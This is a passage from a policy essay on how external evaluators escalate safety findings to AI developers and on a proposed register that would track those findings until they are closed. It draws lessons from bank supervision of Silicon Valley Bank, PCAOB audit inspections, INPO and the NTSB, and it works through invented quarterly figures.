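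The public record doesn't establish who is right. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, and a company needs to be able to dismiss someone who breaks its security rules. The researchers have given more detail, but they have an obvious interest in how the story is told. Wang's case may also have little to do with evaluators. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI gave its most serious explanation in the form that is hardest to check later.

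The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. OpenAI hasn't ended that work, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded evaluators. The effect on employees who still work there is harder to see. In their letter, they told Forlini's readers that colleagues had become "afraid to speak" up. If even the person assigned to talk to evaluators can lose his job over how he did it, his successor will probably tell them less and check more of it with a lawyer first.

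SB 53 may not have helped the three even if they were covered employees with a serious danger to report, because it protects disclosures to public authorities and colleagues, and METR is neither. A developer could remove much of the uncertainty by giving each contact person a written list of what they may share with an evaluator and settling doubtful cases before anyone sends the material.

### Going to the public

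Although the public can't order a developer to fix a problem, customers can stop buying its products, journalists can ask questions, and legislators can call an executive to a hearing. Anyone not bound by a confidentiality agreement can take a finding to the public, but an evaluator can do so only as far as her contract allows, including its rules on redaction.

Escalating an unresolved finding works best as a routine. Charnock and colleagues recommend that an evaluator's public reports list the recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer would publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it is declining the others, and would update it regularly. Readers could then see that a problem was still on the list for a third quarter without anyone having to leak it.

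When an evaluator suddenly warns the public, readers may not be able to tell a severe finding from a grievance, and the evaluator can normally do this only once with each developer. A public warning makes sense when people are in danger now and everyone with the power to act has refused to.

### Dates for the invented finding

The evaluator could put the following steps in her contract. The dates assume that she gets no adequate answer from anyone.

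| Recipient | Trigger | She writes on | She waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team responsible for the safeguard | She has a finding | 3 March | 3 days |
| The executive responsible for safety | The team hasn't tried to reproduce the failures, or has no plan to deal with them before launch | 6 March | 3 days |
| The board's safety committee | The executive doesn't reply, or will launch without reducing the risk | 9 March | 14 days |
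| The government body named in the contract | The committee doesn't reply, or leaves a risk of mass harm in place | 23 March | Until the publication deadline |
| The public | The 60-day deadline passes | 2 May | |

The letter would reach the committee the day before the launch, too late for it to investigate the safeguard. She should ask for a small measure the committee can decide on quickly, such as limiting the length of conversations until the engineers have checked her result.

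The safeguard would keep failing while she waited. With 10,000 similar conversations a day and the corrected failure rate of 3.6 per cent, it would fail about 360 times a day, or about 4,700 times between the launch on 10 March and her letter to the government on 23 March. Most of those failures might be harmless, but if the safeguard concerns biological weapons, even one may be harmful. For a finding that severe, the contract could give the committee 3 days instead of 14. If she learned that someone was already exploiting the weakness, she should tell the executive, the committee and the government on the same day.

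Evaluators should take a minor finding no higher than the executive before including it in the ordinary public report, because committees that receive every small complaint will soon stop reading them.

Each letter should include her original record, any corrections, and what the previous recipient said, including the developer's reasons if it disputes the finding. She should normally copy in the person she is going over, as a courtesy and to give that person a last chance to answer.

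The evaluator can stop escalating the finding once someone with enough authority makes a real decision, even one she dislikes. In the earlier version of the story, the developer said on 1 April that it had repaired the safeguard. If the committee had told her by 20 March that the repair was coming, and had limited long conversations in the meantime, she would have had no reason to write to the government on 23 March.

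## Keeping a register of private findings until they are closed

If a board committee tells the evaluator on 20 March that a repair is coming, someone has to check in April that it was made. By then that person may be following dozens of other findings. A *register* lists each finding's dates, severity, owner and status, and someone updates each entry until the finding is closed. Other industries have followed up private findings for decades, and their experience suggests what an AI register would need.

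### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

US bank examiners who find a weakness can send the bank a confidential "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. According to Banking Dive, these findings carry no fine, but a bank that ignores them may face an enforcement action, which is public and generally includes a fine.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that the bank had 31 unaddressed warnings when it failed, triple the average for its peers. Supervisors had sent the bank and its parent company 54 findings since 2019.

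The Federal Reserve later published the list. Twelve of the 31 findings were marked for immediate attention, and the oldest had been open for 45 months. Six concerned liquidity, a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. All six dated from 2 November 2021, 16 months before depositors withdrew so much that the bank collapsed. The examiners had recorded a weakness close to the one that led to the collapse and had told the bank about it.

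The supervisors were much slower to force the company to fix its problems. In August 2022 they gave the parent company a governance rating so low that supervisors are normally expected to follow it with an informal enforcement action. They began to draft one, but several offices had to agree on the text, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. It was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later. In 2021 staff had told the company to expect a similar document about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

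Supervisors were also slow to change the bank's ratings. Its liquidity rating stayed at "Strong" for nine months after the six liquidity findings, then fell only to "Satisfactory". The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

Some critics think the examiners focused on the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared their work to management consulting and argued that they should concentrate on the core financial risks that sank the bank. The list gives this view some support. By a rough count, 13 of the 31 open findings concerned information technology and data security. Only one concerned the modelling of interest-rate risk, although higher rates had caused large losses on the bank's securities. Examiners didn't raise that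 finding until November 2022.

This is one bank, and the review doesn't show how many failures the same system prevented elsewhere. But it is strong evidence that a company can fail despite a complete, accurate list of findings about it. The list set no date on which action would follow automatically if a supervisor didn't block it.

### Twelve months for audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies on US stock markets, does have such a date. When its inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, they put the criticisms in a part of the report that the public can't see. According to PCAOB's *Remediation* page, the firm then has 12 months to address them. Staff review the firm's response to each criticism and make a recommendation, and the Board decides whether the response is satisfactory. If it isn't, the Board publishes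 the criticisms and adds the firm to a public list.

The threat of publication gives a firm's managers a reason to act before the deadline, since they would otherwise lose the secrecy. Congress wrote the arrangement into section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the Board can't quietly extend it as a favour.

However, a firm could probably avoid publication without solving the problem. Under the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the Board will publish its criticisms when a firm has failed to take "sufficiently meaningful steps" within the 12 months. Publication also doesn't guarantee improvement. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB had criticised Deloitte and Grant Thornton over quality control for a fourth year in a row, though the criticisms may have differed from year to year.

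Outsiders also struggle to judge whether the PCAOB is being strict. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, published on a Columbia Law School blog in September 2026, calls the recent improvement in the largest firms' results astonishing. Either the firms have become much better or political pressure has made the regulator more lenient, but "any answer must be speculative" because the PCAOB's internal processes aren't public. An AI register could have the same problem if the number of open findings suddenly fell, and readers would need some way to tell whether the fall reflected repairs or leniency.

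### Nuclear plants and transport accidents

US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating. The chief executives of the other companies learn how the plant compares with theirs, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A bad rating therefore raises a company's premiums and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers, even though the public never sees it.

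INPO also has the backing of a regulator that can shut plants down. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure might work less well among AI developers, because they compete for the same customers and would be tempted to use each other's bad ratings in sales pitches.

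The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes safety recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. It publishes each recommendation with a status, such as "Open – Unacceptable Response" or "Closed – Acceptable Action", and its own board members decide which status applies. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to a recommendation addressed to it.

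Public tracking can keep a recommendation from being forgotten, but it does not ensure that anyone carries it out. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began pressing for technology that stops a train automatically before a crash. Congress did not require it until 2008, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

| System | Who sees the finding | Who checks the fix | What happens if there is no fix |
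|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners' findings | The bank and its supervisors | The supervisors | They may take enforcement action, with no fixed date |
| PCAOB quality-control criticisms | The audit firm and the PCAOB | PCAOB staff, then the Board | The Board publishes the criticisms after 12 months |
| INPO ratings | The plant's owner, with other chief executives told the rating | INPO, at a later inspection | Peer pressure and higher premiums |
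| NTSB recommendations | Everyone | The NTSB | The recommendation keeps an unfavourable public status |

In every row, someone outside the company decides whether the fix is good enough, whereas AI developers mostly decide that for themselves. The PCAOB's approach fits private AI findings best because it allows secrecy only for a limited period. But its 12-month limit is too long when developers replace models so often, and the 60 days already proposed for the invented evaluator's finding would be a better default.

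### Who enters a finding and who may close it

The evaluator should have to register every finding she gives the developer, including those she only mentions on a call. She should do this within two working days, or on the same day if the finding could lead to mass harm. The developer should have to separately register every finding its staff receive. If the evaluator's list has 41 entries and the developer's has 40, the person keeping the register can ask about the missing one.

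An entry would contain the evaluator's written record, but the prompts and transcripts would stay in a separate restricted folder. The entry also needs a named owner and a due date. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers say publicly who is responsible for each recommendation they accept, and that evaluators recommend how long a repair should take. If developers took the owner and due date from the register, their follow-up reports would be quick to write and easy to check.

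The entry should state from the start what evidence would close the finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. For each serious deficiency, such a body would describe the problem and the evidence needed to show that the company had dealt with it. In the invented case, the evaluator might write "no failures in 300 new conversations with the deployed version". Agreeing this in March would prevent an argument in April over whether 50 conversations were enough.

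The evaluator who made a finding would normally close it once it has been fixed and retested. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the company submits its corrections, and the verifier retests them and looks for related problems the repair may have caused. If the two sides still disagree about a technical point, a panel that took no part in the original evaluation reviews it. Unresolved issues stay visible in the record.

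A developer could close a finding on its own word only if it had offered the evaluator a retest and she had no time to do one.

A finding's closed status should also expire. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the developer introduced a new model or redesigned a safeguard, the register entry would change from "fixed and retested" to "retest due". This wouldn't imply that the developer had done anything wrong, but it would keep a hospital from relying on a test of a model it no longer uses.

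Kalkar and colleagues propose several tiers of access to evaluators' reports. The table adapts them to a register.

| Reader | What they can read |
|---|---|
| The evaluator and the developer | Full entries from their own evaluations |
| The body that keeps the register | All entries in full, and the evidence on request |
| The developer's board committee | All severe or overdue entries in full |
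| A regulator or court | The full record when the developer needs to take corrective action |
| A panel settling a dispute | The parts of the record that bear on the dispute |
| A business that uses the model | Findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's trade secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across developers |
| The public | Quarterly totals, and a summary of each overdue finding |

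The board committee's row and the overdue summaries in the last row are additions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the public a structured statement of what each evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits. That would help readers understand an evaluation, but a developer could leave a serious problem unfixed for a year without the statement changing. Publishing a summary on the due date, as the PCAOB does after 12 months, would give the developer a reason to fix the problem in time. The board committee should automatically receive the full entry on the same day, so that staff at the register couldn't delay it by deciding whether to send it or by spending seven months drafting the letter.

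The researchers who counted developers' responses for the Belfer Center also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They call for formal mechanisms from access to follow-up, and a register would supply some of these. It would also link each repair to the numbered finding that prompted it, so researchers could count the unannounced repairs that the Belfer Center count could not include.

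Who should keep the register is less clear. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body, either a government agency or a separate institution, to decide which organisations qualify as verifiers. That body could also keep the register. California passed a law in September 2026 that will have a state agency designate such organisations, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use one. Until a government requires a register, developers and evaluators would have to create it by contract and pay a neutral body to hold it. A developer that disliked its figures in the register could leave when the contract ended, but the public should at least be told that it had left.

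### A quarter in figures

Suppose one developer's register opens on 1 January, and the keeper publishes these invented totals at the end of March.

| Line in the summary | Findings |
|---|---|
| Open at the start of the quarter | 0 |
| Entered during the quarter | 40 |
| Closed after a retest | 22 |
| Closed on the developer's word | 6 |
| Open at the end of the quarter | 12 |
| Overdue, out of those 12 | 5 |

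The developer could truthfully announce that it had closed 28 of 40 findings, or 70 per cent. Outsiders have confirmed only 22 of those repairs, or 55 per cent of all findings.

Reporting failed retests would help readers judge the six unconfirmed repairs. Suppose evaluators retested 26 other repairs, and 22 passed and 4 failed, leaving those 4 findings open. The failure rate would be about 15 per cent. If the six unconfirmed repairs fail at the same rate, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one doesn't work. They could well be worse, because a developer that doubts a repair has a reason to offer the retest at an inconvenient time.

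The overdue figure can also understate how often the developer misses deadlines. Five out of 40 is 12.5 per cent, but with a 60-day deadline, a finding entered in February or March can't be overdue by the end of March. If the 40 findings arrived evenly over the 90 days, only about 13 had reached their deadlines, and the developer missed 5 of those, or 38 per cent. The summary should therefore give the number of findings that came due during the quarter as well as the number that are late.

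Next quarter's summary has to begin with the 12 findings still open. Suppose evaluators enter 35 more, 2 old findings reopen because a new model fails the retest, and 30 close. The register should then show 12 + 35 + 2 − 30 = 19 open findings. If the developer's summary shows 15, a reader can tell that four are unaccounted for, even without access to the register. Evaluators sometimes withdraw a finding that turns out to be a bug in the test, so withdrawals need their own line. Without one, the developer could claim that the four missing findings had been withdrawn.

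The keeper should break the open findings down by severity and give the age of the oldest one, because one severe finding that has been open since January matters more than twelve trivial ones. Silicon Valley Bank's total of 31 was alarming partly because examiners could compare it with the totals at similar banks. The keeper should also list the number of evaluations next to the totals, as public notices should, to make comparisons between AI developers fairer.

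### If people go back to the phone

A register might encourage the unrecorded conversations it is meant to replace. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. An engineer who knows that any remark could start a 60-day clock may ask the evaluator to keep a suspicion to herself for now.

The register can make it less tempting to leave findings out. The "suspected" label already proposed for contracts could keep an early result out of the published totals for 14 days while the developer tries to reproduce it. The label would then expire, so nobody could use it to hide a finding permanently. At the end of each quarter, the register's keeper would separately ask the evaluator and the developer's contact person to confirm in writing that they know of no missing finding. Most people would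 hesitate to sign a false statement, even about a phone call they could otherwise easily forget.

Lawmakers could go further and make recording a finding promptly in the register count as evidence of good faith if a regulator later investigates, which contracts alone can't do. The aviation reporting system similarly rewards pilots who report within ten days.

Double entry can catch a finding that one party leaves out, but it fails when both prefer to leave it out. An evaluator who wants to be invited back and a developer who wants a clean summary can agree on the phone that a problem wasn't really a finding, and both can then sign the quarterly statement with a fairly clear conscience. The register would probably record most of the findings that people already write down in emails and reports, but miss some of the ones they most want to keep quiet.

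### Thieves and plaintiffs

A list of every unrepaired weakness at several AI companies would be worth stealing. Leaving out the prompts and transcripts reduces the danger considerably, because a thief would still have to write a script that beats the safeguard. The keeper could also store each developer's entries separately, so one break-in wouldn't expose them all.

But a hint may be enough for a skilled attacker, because the entries would show which weaknesses the developer had repaired and which it had left alone, saving weeks of searching. Separate storage would also make it harder to notice that three developers have the same flaw. For the few findings where even a one-line description is dangerous, the register should contain only a number, a severity rating and a due date.

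Lawyers would want the register too, and courts and agencies could demand it just as they can demand an evaluator's report. An overdue finding about a safeguard that later failed would greatly help anyone suing the company.

A developer that fixes problems on time could use the same record in its defence. Connecticut has begun to put this kind of incentive into law. Under its pilot programme, passed in May 2026, companies verified by an approved organisation can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A legislature could also shield the register from private lawsuits, as US law does with the PCAOB's inspection files.

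That shield would need limits. If it covered everything in the register, a company could enter an embarrassing finding mainly to keep it out of court, and people harmed by the model might never learn that the developer had been warned. It seems fairer to protect entries until their due dates and let courts see them afterward. Developers with many overdue findings would gain nothing from this protection and would have the most reason not to take part.

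### Splitting and downgrading

Publishing totals gives people a reason to improve the totals instead of the safeguards. In the invented case, two scripts caused all 12 failures. The developer could ask to replace the single finding with three: the first script works, the second works, and similar scripts may work. An engineer could block both scripts in an afternoon, and the summary would then show two of three findings closed, although the general weakness remained.

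Only the evaluator should be able to split a finding. The parts should keep the original number and due date, and the original should count as one open finding until every part is closed. Any change in a finding's severity should require the evaluator's agreement, and the summary should include the number of downgrades. The evaluator could still give in to pressure to downgrade findings, but readers of the summary would ask why a developer had, for example, nine downgrades in a quarter.

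These rules wouldn't protect the register from a change in the definition of a finding. Bank supervisors recently made such a change, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, describes in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Under a rule the OCC issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), examiners at the two agencies may now issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or could put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. They can call lesser weaknesses "supervisory observations", which nobody has to present to the bank's board. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters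 requiring attention* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported in March that the OCC was already checking whether its outstanding confidential warnings fitted the new focus on material financial risk. Such a review can shorten the list of open findings even if banks have fixed nothing.

The change is meant to make examiners concentrate on what could cause a bank to fail, which is reasonable, and critics of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision wanted much the same thing. The OCC also published the manual its examiners use for these findings for the first time, so outsiders can see what now counts as a finding. But an AI regulator under political pressure could redefine half of its open findings as observations and announce a great improvement in safety. Publishing the totals under both the old and new definitions for a year would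 reveal this but not prevent it, and a regulator that wanted to hide the change could decline to publish the old totals.

### Too few people to follow up

From 2016 to 2022, the US banking sector's assets grew by 37 per cent while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3 per cent. The hours that supervisors spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing fast. The San Francisco team asked in 2021 for a total of 20 staff and had 15 at the end of 2022. An AI regulator would start with far fewer people than the Federal Reserve has.

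A small staff could keep the register, because evaluators would do the retesting and the keeper would mostly check dates and evidence. Suppose six developers each receive 40 findings a quarter, or 240 in total. Routine checks, at two hours per finding, would take 480 hours. Thoroughly examining one finding in ten, at 20 hours each, would take another 480. The total of 960 hours is about what two full-time people work in a quarter.

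Those thorough checks would also help with the doubts about the PCAOB's results. If the keeper randomly picked closed findings to check and published how many closures held up, readers could tell whether a falling total reflected repairs.

The estimate could easily be too low. AI models now find software flaws far faster than people can patch them, and evaluators who use models to test other models may soon produce hundreds of findings a quarter instead of 40. The keeper would then have to group similar findings and deal with the severe ones first. Retesting could become the bottleneck because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff.

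A regulator also needs staff who can act on overdue findings. Clerks can notice that a severe finding has passed its deadline, but they can't judge whether the developer's excuse is sound or make the developer restrict the model until the repair is ready. That takes lawyers, a senior official willing to argue with the developer, and technical experts, who could earn much more at AI companies.
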